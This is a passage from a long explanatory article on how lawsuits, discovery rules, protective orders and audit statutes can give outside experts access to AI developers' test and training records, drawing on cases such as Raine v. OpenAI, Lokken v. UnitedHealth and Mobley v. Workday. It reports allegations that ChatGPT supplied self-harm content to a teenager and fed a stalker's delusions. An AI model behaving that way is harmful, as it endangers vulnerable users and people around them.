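# How civil liability and audit law can open AI developers' evaluation and training records to independent auditors

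## What the records are, who holds them and which legal routes lead to them

Companies that develop AI systems keep records of how they trained each model, how they tested it and why they released it. By default, outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish, usually a "system card" that summarises a model's safety tests at launch. Two bodies of law can give outsiders access to more of these records. Civil liability law determines when a person or company must pay for harm to someone else, and it gives each side of a lawsuit ways to get evidence from the other. Audit law requires a company to let an outside examiner check its work, even if no one has sued.

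Such records are central to a suit that Matthew and Maria Raine brought against OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. The parents argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users about it. In their *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson et al., 2025), they allege that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 2024 and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

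The parents' best figures come from a system card that OpenAI published in August 2025 for a later model, GPT-5. The card includes GPT-4o as a comparison. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a perfect score when testers sent one prompt at a time, but scored 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations.

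The parents cannot say when OpenAI learned of the flaw. Under their complaint, it could have found the flaw in testing and released the model anyway, or found it in the months after launch. The timing matters because a claim for failure to warn depends largely on what the company knew, or could have known, at the time. Elsewhere the parents allege that internal test data showed the loosened safeguards failing, but only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something a client believes without first-hand knowledge. Dated test results, which OpenAI holds, would largely settle the matter.

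### Evaluation records and training records

Evaluation records are the test plans, results, red-team reports (on deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), incident logs and release decisions that show what a developer knew about a model's behaviour. A test plan lists the failures the developer thought worth checking for, a dated result shows when it found one, and a release memo may name the people who considered the warning and released the model anyway. The records can also clear a developer, since thorough tests that found no problems are good evidence of reasonable care.

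Training records are the datasets, lists of data sources, training logs, code and saved model versions that show how a model was made. An author who suspects copying needs the datasets, while someone who argues that a safer design was available needs the code and the logs of what the developer tried. Developers often update and retire models, so an expert may need a saved version to rerun the exact model the claimant used.

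Published descriptions are a poor substitute for the records themselves. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, give the example of FST, a DNA analysis program. Its source code contained a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt, and nobody could have found that choice in the documentation. Reviewers found it only because a court had ordered the code's release.

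Developers also log how people use their products, and these logs bear on causation because they can show what the system did in one person's case and what the company could have noticed. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. Such logs can decide a case. After a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, the plaintiffs hired a self-described hacker, who recovered a key piece of data from a chip in the car. According to The Spokesman-Review, Tesla later told the court that its own servers had held the data all along. Jurors returned a $243 million verdict against the company, and in February 2026 the judge refused to set it aside (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions*, 2026). Chatbot users have no such chip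 to recover data from. They may have their own transcripts, but the model and the moderation scores stay on the developer's servers.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Here, an independent auditor is a person outside the developer who examines its records or models. These auditors have quite different employers and loyalties.

In a lawsuit, the auditor is usually an expert hired and paid by the claimant or the developer. The expert works with that side's lawyers, writes a report and may testify. The expert normally receives confidential records under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the records and what they may do with them. An expert who finds something alarming in a developer's test results therefore cannot simply publish it. The public learns only what comes out in open court or in unsealed filings, which is often very little.

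A judge can instead appoint a neutral expert, who answers to the court and reports findings to both sides. Federal judges in the United States can do this but seldom do. The same limits on publication usually apply.

The developer typically chooses and pays an auditor who works under a statute, while the statute determines who receives the report: the company, a regulator or, in some shortened form, the public. An auditor chosen and paid this way may favor the developer. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, asks whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits only to their clients or also as "public fiduciaries", people with a legal duty to the public. The Future Society, a nonprofit, had warned the agency about "liability-washing", where a company buys an outside audit to escape liability. It also opposed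 making auditors carry all the liability, since that would assume they already know how to audit for novel risks.

### How a lawsuit reaches the evidence

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the claimant (the plaintiff, in American courts) sets out the facts and the legal claims. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, would not support a valid claim. If the case survives, the main work is discovery, in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, including documents, written answers and sworn testimony. The European term is disclosure of evidence, and European law generally allows less of it. In American federal courts, the evidence must be relevant and the demand must be proportional, meaning that what is at stake justifies the expense and intrusion. A developer that is not a party to the case has stronger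 protection, which matters when, for example, a rejected job applicant sues an employer that bought its screening software from the developer.

After discovery, cases settle far more often than they go to trial. Cen and colleagues found that when courts compelled disclosure in AI-related cases, the discovery of clear flaws often led the parties to settle. Settlement may be good for the claimant, but it tends to leave the records under the protective order, where nobody outside the case can read them.

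In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated in a single proceeding for shared discovery and legal questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). A single production of test results could therefore serve many families. In mid-October eight state attorneys general and five sets of private claimants sued the company within two days. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes insufficient safety testing as one of the states' themes. The states filed separately, so judges in several courts may have to rule on demands for much the same records.

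Access to these records matters because claimants carry most of the burden of proof, which is the duty to bring evidence on a point and persuade the court of it, or risk losing. In an American civil case, they generally have to show that their version is more likely true than not. If nobody can establish what a test found, the missing evidence counts against the claimant.

The burden of proof can shift during a US employment discrimination case. The claimant must first show that a hiring practice has unequal effects on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice serves a real business need. If the employer succeeds, the claimant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical claimant who reaches this last step in a case about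 an AI tool that screens applications and video interviews. Training an alternative model takes too much computing power, and gathering the data costs too much. The claimant asks for the developer's data and for access to the model, but the judge accepts that both are trade secrets. Mathematical shortcuts work on simple categories but not on text and video. The claimant gives up, even though a less discriminatory model may well exist.

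Lawmakers can ease the burden of proof with a rebuttable presumption, a fact the court must take as true once a party proves some other specified fact, unless the other side disproves it. For instance, courts have long presumed that a letter arrived if the sender proves it was properly addressed and posted. The recipient then has to prove that it did not arrive. In AI cases, a presumption can spare a claimant from proving something that only the developer's records would show.

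Claimants also have a limited time to sue, called the limitation period, which often starts when they knew or should have known of the harm and its cause. NTIA noted that it can be hard to recognize that an AI system led to a harm, as well as to prove it. The Raines found their son's conversations only because they searched his devices after his death. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm may have no device to search for evidence.

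### Seven things developers have and claimants lack

*Barriers to Evidence*, by Cen and colleagues, lists seven sources of imbalance between the two sides. Four are things a developer could in principle hand over: the model, data, documentation and logs. The model comes first because a claimant with access to it can test it directly on new inputs. Data includes the text used for initial training, the human feedback used to refine the model and the benchmarks used to score it. Documentation records design decisions and what people in the organisation knew. Outsiders can rarely infer these from the product, so developers guard the documentation closely. Logs show how the system behaved after its public release, if the developer kept them.

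The remaining three are expertise, compute (processing power) and infrastructure (the in-house tools that make a large model practical to study). They get less attention in arguments about access, but a claimant who obtains training logs gains little from them without the money to hire someone who can interpret them. Claimants also need expertise to request the right records. Someone who does not know how developers run multi-turn tests will not know to ask for the results, and a developer can easily resist a vague demand.

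Good documentation and enough compute to run systematic tests may partly make up for limited access to the model. For example, a 2025 paper by Cen and colleagues proposes a method in which a claimant trains as few as seven small models and uses a formula to estimate how fair a large one could have been at the same level of performance. This greatly reduces the compute needed, but the developer would still have to supply a small sample of the training data and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data went into it. The experiments also used synthetic data, so the method's value in a real dispute is still uncertain.

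### The Catch-22

Developers resist demands for records by arguing that the claimant has not shown a need for them, perhaps because published descriptions or the developer's own studies are enough. They also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or cost too much, even if the claimant needs the records. Cen and colleagues call this combination a "Catch-22" because claimants must justify access with information that they can get only through access. They call the wider condition the "privatization of proof", in which a private party controls the evidence, can demand a justification for access and can prevent claimants from obtaining what they need to provide it.

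Suppose the Raines ask for every long-conversation test that OpenAI ran before May 2024. OpenAI could reply that its system cards already describe its testing and that the parents have no sign of any other testing. The parents would need to see the unpublished results to show that they differ from what the system cards describe.

*Barriers to Evidence* reports that courts declined to order disclosure of the source code for TrueAllele, another DNA analysis program, in 21 of 24 proceedings. Those disputes concerned forensic evidence in criminal cases. This trap is looser for civil claimants in the United States, because a complaint that states a valid claim opens the way to discovery before the claimant has proved anything, though claimants must still defend each demand as relevant and proportional. The Raines could also draw on a comparison that OpenAI chose to publish in the GPT-5 system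 card, but another developer might not have published one.

### Three routes to the records

The most direct route is a court order. A judge who finds a demand relevant and proportional can compel the developer to produce its records or let an expert inspect them. Cen, Ismael and Zheng propose a three-part test for such rulings.

The law can also put a developer at a legal disadvantage if it refuses to open its files. A court can punish spoliation, the destruction or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. It can draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Legislators can create a presumption against a defendant that does not disclose evidence, as the European Union has done in its new product liability directive. They can also offer a liability shield, which protects a developer from some claims if it meets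 conditions such as disclosure or an outside audit.

Both of these routes serve the parties to a lawsuit and give outside auditors no general right to see the records. A university researcher who doubts a developer's safety tests cannot use discovery to check them. An expert who does get access gets it to answer that case's questions, which may not be the ones that matter most to everyone else.

The third route is a statute that requires audits whether or not anyone sues, as Illinois has enacted for large developers of the most advanced models. The auditor can examine a model before it has hurt anybody, though only as far as the statute allows. In its 2024 report, NTIA argued that audits and disclosures can also make it easier to bring cases, because they help people work out what caused a harm. A claimant who knows that an audit report exists can ask for it by name, which is much easier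 to justify than asking for whatever the developer might have found.

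## When United States courts order developers to hand over records

A claimant must get through several steps before a court will order a developer to hand over records, and can lose at any of them. Most rulings so far come from cases about hiring, insurance and forensic software, but they give a fair idea of which records judges will order a company to produce and which objections they accept.

Suits in federal court follow the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. State courts have their own rules, so California's will govern the Raines' demands for OpenAI's records. California's process is much the same, but the state defines relevance somewhat more broadly.

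### Surviving a motion to dismiss

Defendants usually try to end a case before they have to hand over records. To survive a motion to dismiss in federal court, a complaint has to state facts that make the claim plausible, and the judge can pause discovery until ruling on the motion. The claimant therefore has to supply those facts without having seen the company's records.

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which sells hiring software, over more than 100 failed job applications, and argues that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. His evidence includes a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. According to Cen and colleagues, the judge found in July 2024 that the speed and pattern of the rejections plausibly suggested automated screening. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners who say that the insurer's software slowed their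 claims relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black respondents were 39 percent more likely to have had to submit extra paperwork.

Other claimants get stuck before discovery. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI's logs would be the best evidence of what it could have known, but the judge rules on the motion without them. Legal immunity can also delay a case for years. Tawainna Anderson sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died in 2021 attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended. A judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeals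 court revived it in 2024, but it had still not reached discovery when Cen and colleagues reviewed it.

The claims that survive also limit what the claimant can ask for later. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and their families allege that the insurer used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care after hospital stays. The judge found that federal law blocked several of their claims, but she let them sue for breach of contract because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that physicians and clinical staff would make the decisions. Because that claim was narrower, they were later unable to get the program's source code.

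### Requests, objections and the motion to compel

Rule 26 lets each side demand any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Privilege mainly covers confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. A record is relevant if it bears on a fact in dispute, even if a jury could never see it.

To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the records would help resolve the case, and whether the burden of producing them outweighs the likely benefit. The access factor usually favors the claimant in an AI case because the developer holds nearly all the information. Developers tend to argue that producing the records would be too burdensome.

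The claimant then sends a request for production under Rule 34, which must describe the records with reasonable particularity. The claimant can also ask to test or sample something, which might include a saved model. The company normally has 30 days to agree or object with specific reasons. It has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Claimants can also send written questions, called interrogatories, and question witnesses under oath in depositions.

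If the two sides cannot agree, the claimant files a motion to compel, usually before a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who handles much of the pretrial work. Judges have wide discretion and do not all divide the burden the same way. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) in *Lokken*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required the plaintiffs to show relevance and UnitedHealth to show that a request was irrelevant or too burdensome. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) placed the initial burden of showing both relevance and proportionality on the party seeking records. Under that approach, a claimant has to justify the cost of searching files that only the company has seen.

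A court can use a developer's own publications to decide that a request for records is too burdensome. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors suing over the training of Meta's Llama models asked for the raw data behind the datasets used to refine them. Meta had written in a technical paper that the raw data was "massive" compared with what it used. Cen and colleagues report that the court relied on that passage to refuse the request as disproportionate, although Meta had written it to explain how it selected good examples. The court did order Meta to hand over the refined datasets for one safety category, intellectual property.

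A request for records does not fail just because it is large. In January 2026, a judge in the newspapers' copyright litigation against OpenAI upheld an order for the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the magistrate judge had addressed users' privacy by cutting the number from tens of billions, removing identifying details and relying on a protective order.

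### What UnitedHealth had to produce

The March 2026 order in *Lokken* is one of the most detailed rulings on the internal records of a company that uses AI. Judge Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation records, or documents close to them. These covered how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company also had to produce documents about the program from its internal AI Review Board, and to name the board's members and the people who designed and approved nH Predict.

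UnitedHealth had argued that records from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict, were irrelevant. The judge disagreed and set the starting date for policies and training materials at January 2017. A change in the company's practices when it adopted the program could be circumstantial evidence of a breach, and showing such a change requires the earlier records.

The judge refused to order UnitedHealth to hand over the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because they were not relevant to the contract claims. UnitedHealth had promised that physicians would decide, and it could have broken that promise whether or not the program was accurate. A claimant who argues that an AI product was defectively designed would have a stronger argument for obtaining the code. The judge also refused to order the release of records of internal investigations into the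 company's other algorithms and AI tools, but did order it to hand over records of government investigations into its use of AI on claims for post-hospital care.

Some requests failed for lack of evidence. The plaintiffs wanted policies from rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, but a UnitedHealth witness had sworn that nobody used nH Predict there, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. In another dispute, UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had helped decide when to issue notices ending coverage, so the judge required it to identify only those involved in the cases of a sample of 300 potential class members.

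The plaintiffs sued in November 2023, and the judge gave UnitedHealth until March 30, 2026, to hand over the records. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports an extension to produce tens of thousands of documents. An *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) allowed another short extension in May. An *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence in support of a class action to September 14. An independent expert working for the plaintiffs would therefore have seen many of the records well over two years after the case began.

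### "A human made the decision"

UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict only guides its staff. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, said the tool does not make coverage determinations, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's. Many companies say something similar about their AI tools. This is a defense to the claim, but it can also keep the records closed, because the company can argue that the software is irrelevant if a person made the decision.

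In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether the program had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, and the company would then seek judgment in its favor. UnitedHealth might have won by showing that a physician signed each denial, without any inquiry into how the program influenced the physicians. The plaintiffs allege that the program influenced the physicians a great deal, and that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1 percent of the length the program predicted and disciplined employees who deviated.

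Judge Elkins refused in September 2025 to split discovery into stages. The plaintiffs would have to go through discovery twice if UnitedHealth lost at the first stage, and the supposedly narrow question amounted to the named plaintiffs' whole case. When the company raised the same defense against naming the program's developers, the judge replied that the parties could argue about the program's role later. This seems right, since the records would settle what that role was.

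State Farm had more success in *Huskey*. It acknowledges using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools to route claims and flag possible fraud, but says that employees decide each claim individually. That distinction matters because *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, makes it hard to bring a class action over many separate decisions by individual managers. A magistrate judge limited the first phase of discovery to identifying the tools. That phase produced about 14,700 pages, according to Cen and colleagues, but no data on individual claims. State Farm's lawyers objected that questions about how the tools worked were outside its scope, and the plaintiffs never learned whether anyone had tested the tools for racial bias.

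State Farm then asked the court to decide immediately whether the case could be a class action, using the record State Farm had helped to limit. The court refused in June 2025 and ordered a second phase. The homeowners now want each tool's inputs and outputs for each claim, which could show whether the software or the employees caused the differences.

The wording of the claims explains much of the difference between the two cases. UnitedHealth had promised patients a human decision, so its defense made the program's role central to the dispute. State Farm had made no such promise, and the plaintiffs suing it need the records to show that the software was a common cause.

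### Workday's bias tests

In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs asked for data that Workday had used to test its hiring tools for bias. Workday first answered that its skills-matching tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such evaluation data existed. The plaintiffs pointed out that the company's own AI Fact Sheet described statistical testing for bias. The court still accepted Workday's answer in May 2025 and asked for further arguments about audits that the company's lawyers had directed.

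Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on the lawyer-directed testing on May 29, 2026. Favro, in *AI Governance*, reports that the judge rejected Workday's claim that the test data was irrelevant but agreed that it was privileged. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, and only people who needed the data for that purpose could see it. The plaintiffs argued that test data consists of facts, which privilege does not normally protect. The judge answered that the lawyers' choice of data could reveal their thinking.

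The Fact Sheet did not help the plaintiffs here either. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a company does not give up privilege merely by mentioning outside court that it tests for bias. They advise companies to have lawyers direct such testing. Workday could therefore tell customers that it had tested its tools and still withhold the test data from the plaintiffs, who say those tools rejected them.

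The plaintiffs also wanted data on applicants for jobs with Workday's customers, so that an expert could compare rejection rates. Workday processes that data, but its contracts leave ownership with the employers, as CDF Labor Law (2026) notes. Judge Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand and so did not "control" it under Rule 34. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged everyone involved to reach an agreement.

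The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports on its own workforce and its federal contractor compliance documents. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so these records could show whether it knew of unequal results. The case continues, and in July 2026 District Judge Rita Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed the age discrimination claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

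### When the developer is not a party

A claimant who sues a developer's customer can use Rule 34 only against the customer, and needs a Rule 45 subpoena to get records from the developer. The claimant's lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense, and a judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. A judge may also cancel one that demands trade secrets. If the developer objects in writing, it can generally wait for a court order before producing anything. The claimant usually has to seek that order from the court for the place where the developer must comply, so the decision may fall to a different court and a judge unfamiliar with the case.

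The developer also risks less by resisting when it is not a party to the lawsuit. A party that withholds evidence risks sanctions that can damage its case, such as an adverse inference, while a nonparty mainly risks being held in contempt of court if it ignores an order.

Houston teachers sued their school district over its use of scores from EVAAS, a program made by the software company SAS, in decisions about dismissals. The district refused to provide the source code, saying that it was SAS's trade secret and that the district did not have it. The teachers' expert eventually saw much of the code under a protective order but still could not reproduce the scores, because each one depended on data about every other teacher. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

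Subpoenas can still force a non-party to hand over records, as in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. The case concerned MiDAS, a Michigan system that automatically accused people of unemployment fraud. A state review of more than 22,000 of its findings concluded that 93 percent involved no fraud. The state's unemployment agency, which was not a defendant, held many of the records. It estimated that checking contractors' emails for privileged material would cost $1.5 million, and it volunteered only 11 emails. After eight months of noncompliance, the court ordered the agency to comply, as Cen and colleagues recount. The court refused to make anyone reimburse the agency for the privilege review, because the agency alone controlled that cost.

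### The TrueAllele cases

The best count of how courts rule on requests for developers' records comes from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics. It analyzes mixed DNA samples and calculates how strongly they point to a particular person. Defendants have repeatedly asked for its source code so that their experts could look for errors, and courts refused in 21 of 24 proceedings.

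*People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, decided in California in 2015, is a typical refusal. An appeals court reversed a trial judge's disclosure order, reasoning that the defense already understood TrueAllele's method from patents and published articles, and that studies had tested the program's reliability. Mark Perlin, the program's developer, had produced much of that evidence. He had a financial interest in TrueAllele and testified for the prosecution.

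A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* in 2021 and ordered production under a protective order. The defense pointed to FST, the rival program whose code contained an error that its documentation did not reveal. The judges also noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed ones. All of the studies predated the version of TrueAllele used in the case. The judges gave little weight to earlier rulings from other courts because those courts had relied on the same evidence without questioning it.

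The FST example was probably the most important difference, since courts had already seen the developer's studies in earlier cases. In all three cases that granted access, the defense could show that independent reviewers had found errors in comparable software that other methods had missed. This is an awkward way out of the Catch-22, since the defendant in *Pickett* could explain why the code mattered only because a court in another case had already opened a competitor's code.

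The 21 refusals are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the courts followed one another's rulings. Cen and colleagues also argue that the pattern holds whichever legal test a court applies to scientific evidence. It largely does among state courts, but their survey includes only one federal case, and the court in that case granted access.

A civil claimant should have better odds than 3 in 24. Criminal defendants have no equivalent of Rule 26, and most of these disputes were about whether a jury should hear the DNA evidence at all. Cybergenetics was also an outside vendor, while a developer in a civil suit is often the defendant and has to answer requests directly. But criminal defendants usually lost even though they may lose their freedom and have a constitutional right to confront the evidence against them. Courts accepted the arguments that published descriptions are enough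 and that the developer has already tested its product, and an AI company can make the same arguments.

A court can also accept that secrecy is a problem without ordering disclosure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found it enough that Loomis could check the score and the information that went into it. It did not order disclosure of how the program weighed each factor, but it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the secrecy and about the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin's population.

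Civil claimants have sometimes obtained almost everything they asked for. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a budget tool that had cut their Medicaid services, and the court ordered the state to produce the training data and the weight given to each variable. The plaintiffs also asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, but the state had none to produce because it had never run any.

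### A three-part test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a test that they hope would make rulings on AI evidence more consistent. Judges don't have to follow this academic proposal, but it builds on relevance, proportionality and other ideas that courts already use.

The judge first compares what each side has of the seven kinds of access, such as access to models, data and computing power. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.

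The second step asks whether the request is proportionate. The judge identifies the minimum access that would let the claimant reproduce the basic elements of the legal claim, and uses it as a baseline. The request passes if

$$\frac{B_{\text{request}}}{R_{\text{request}}} \geq \frac{B_{\text{baseline}}}{R_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here *B* is the claimant's benefit from access, measured as what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. *R* is the developer's risk, measured as its possible loss multiplied by the likelihood of that loss, for example the value of a trade secret times the chance of a leak. A claimant who asks only for the baseline always passes, because the two ratios are then equal.

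In the third step, the developer can offer a substitute, such as a supervised test or a search of its data. The substitute must be equally useful for what the claimant wants to prove and cannot lower the ratio that the judge accepted. A developer that values secrecy above all can accept an adverse inference instead of opening its files.

In the paper's example of the test, a publisher has saved chatbot outputs containing long passages from its paywalled articles. The developer replies that the model was only predicting ordinary journalistic language. The publisher passes the first step because it has the articles and the outputs, while the developer has the training data, the models and the logs. The baseline is permission to query the relevant models systematically and see how many articles they reproduce.

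The publisher might also ask to search the training data, and the court could allow this unless the developer shows a serious business risk. The court would probably refuse a request for a full copy of the data or the model weights. It might allow access to user logs without identifying details, as evidence of how widely the model had spread the articles.

A publisher might ask to query older models. If models released before an article cannot reproduce it but similar models released afterward can, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation for the later models' output. The developer might object that it has retired the older models and that running them again would cost too much, and offer instead to search the training data for the publisher's web addresses or for matching strings of words. The judge would then have to decide whether that search is as useful as querying the older models.

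### Can a judge estimate these quantities?

Courts probably could not apply this test with much precision. Suppose, using invented figures, that query access would cost the publisher $200,000 to replicate and exposes the developer to an expected loss of $10,000. The baseline ratio of benefit to expected loss is then 20. Suppose also that a search of the training data has a benefit of $3 million and that a leak would cost the developer $10 million. If the chance of a leak is 1 percent, the expected loss is $100,000 and the ratio is 30, so the request passes. If the chance is 2 percent, the ratio falls to 15 and the request fails. No judge can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent one, and most of the evidence about it would come from the developer.

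The measure of benefit is also odd. It spares the judge from predicting who will win, but it depends on how expensive something is to replicate, which may have little to do with how much it would prove. Model weights that cost $100 million to train would score very highly even if a short memo proved more. Cen and colleagues expect a request for weights to fail because the added benefit would be small, but that conclusion fits poorly with their definition of benefit.

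The baseline can also work against claimants. If anyone can already pay to use a model, letting the claimant query it adds almost no risk. The baseline ratio divides by that risk, so it becomes very large, and nearly any request for internal records would fail. The test's first step also requires the claimant to need the access, while Rule 26 requires only relevance and proportionality. A claimant who already has a decent case could therefore do worse under the test than under the present rule.

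The test is more useful as a list of questions, asked in order, than as a calculation. Its best feature is that a developer who claims a trade secret must also describe the risk and offer something equally useful. Judges could also reduce the guesswork by ordering samples. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case from the early 2000s, the court ordered a sample of old emails restored from backup tapes before deciding whether restoring the rest was worth the cost. A judge could likewise order a few months of test results first. None of this would have helped the plaintiffs in *Mobley*, though, because they lost on privilege and control, which the test does not address.

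### Suits over harm from chatbots

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no widely reported rulings ordering an AI developer to produce its safety-test records in a suit over chatbot harm. No civil suit over the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, appears to have led to a ruling on such records either. The known rulings in chatbot cases deal mostly with other issues.

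The most prominent case concerns the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that the shooting killed eight people and injured 27. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the company to make the attacker's ChatGPT conversations public on December 8, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to give specific, compelling reasons for secrecy.

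This ruling concerned whether to unseal records, which is different from discovery. It shows that a developer may have trouble keeping records secret once they become part of a court case. But the conversations contain only what one user wrote and how ChatGPT replied, not what OpenAI's tests had found beforehand.

In April 2026 another plaintiff, identified as Jane Doe, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he was harassing her. Her *Complaint* (2026) relies partly on what OpenAI's automated safety system had detected by August 2025. Within days of suing, she requested expedited discovery in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). At an emergency hearing on April 13, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker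 to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

In October 2026 a federal judge granted part of Apple's request for expedited discovery against OpenAI in a trade secrets suit and allowed Apple to depose the company (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit*, 2026). That dispute is about hardware secrets and former Apple employees, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a judge would treat safety tests.

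The Raines and other families probably have a good argument for obtaining the test records. Test results with dates bear more directly on their claims than the AI Review Board's documents did on the contract claims in *Lokken*. Proportionality should also favor the families, because test reports are far smaller than training data and contain much less about individual users.

Privilege is the greater obstacle. Workday won because lawyers had selected the data and used the tests for legal advice rather than for business. A developer that tests a model to decide whether to release it, and publishes some of the results in a system card, would struggle to make the same argument. But it could have its lawyers direct separate tests on the failures most likely to lead to lawsuits, and those results would be much harder to obtain.

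## How an expert examines secret records

A judge who orders a developer to open its records usually also limits who may see them, where, and for what purpose. These limits can determine whether an expert finds anything useful.

### Protective orders

Rule 26(c) allows a federal judge to issue a protective order for good cause, and it specifically mentions trade secrets. The two sides usually negotiate the terms and the judge signs them. Most orders sort records into tiers. The claimant, the lawyers and the experts on the case can generally see ordinary confidential records. Records marked "attorneys' eyes only" go to outside lawyers and approved experts but not to the claimant, who might be a competitor. Some orders add a stricter tier for source code, which the expert reads on a computer with no internet connection and can print only in short excerpts.

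Before an expert sees the most sensitive tiers, the claimant's lawyers usually have to name that person to the developer, which can object and may well do so if the expert also advises a rival. Few people outside the large companies know how to examine these systems, so losing one expert can delay a claimant by months.

Some access terms are so strict that the access is nearly worthless. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey case about DNA software, Cybergenetics offered to let the defense inspect its source code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance. The reviewer could take only handwritten notes and would have to accept an automatic $1 million penalty and carry $3 million in insurance. Cen and colleagues report that the court found these terms too burdensome for any meaningful review.

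### Searching OpenAI's training data

The fullest public account of an inspection at an AI developer comes from the suit The New York Times filed against Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper alleges that the companies copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. A federal court in Manhattan now handles the case together with similar suits from other publishers. OpenAI declined on commercial grounds to hand over its training datasets and offered an inspection instead.

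At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. She ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment where the publishers could run their own searches. OpenAI supplied two virtual machines (simulated computers running on larger ones) and proposed that the publishers use them on laptops in a single room in San Francisco.

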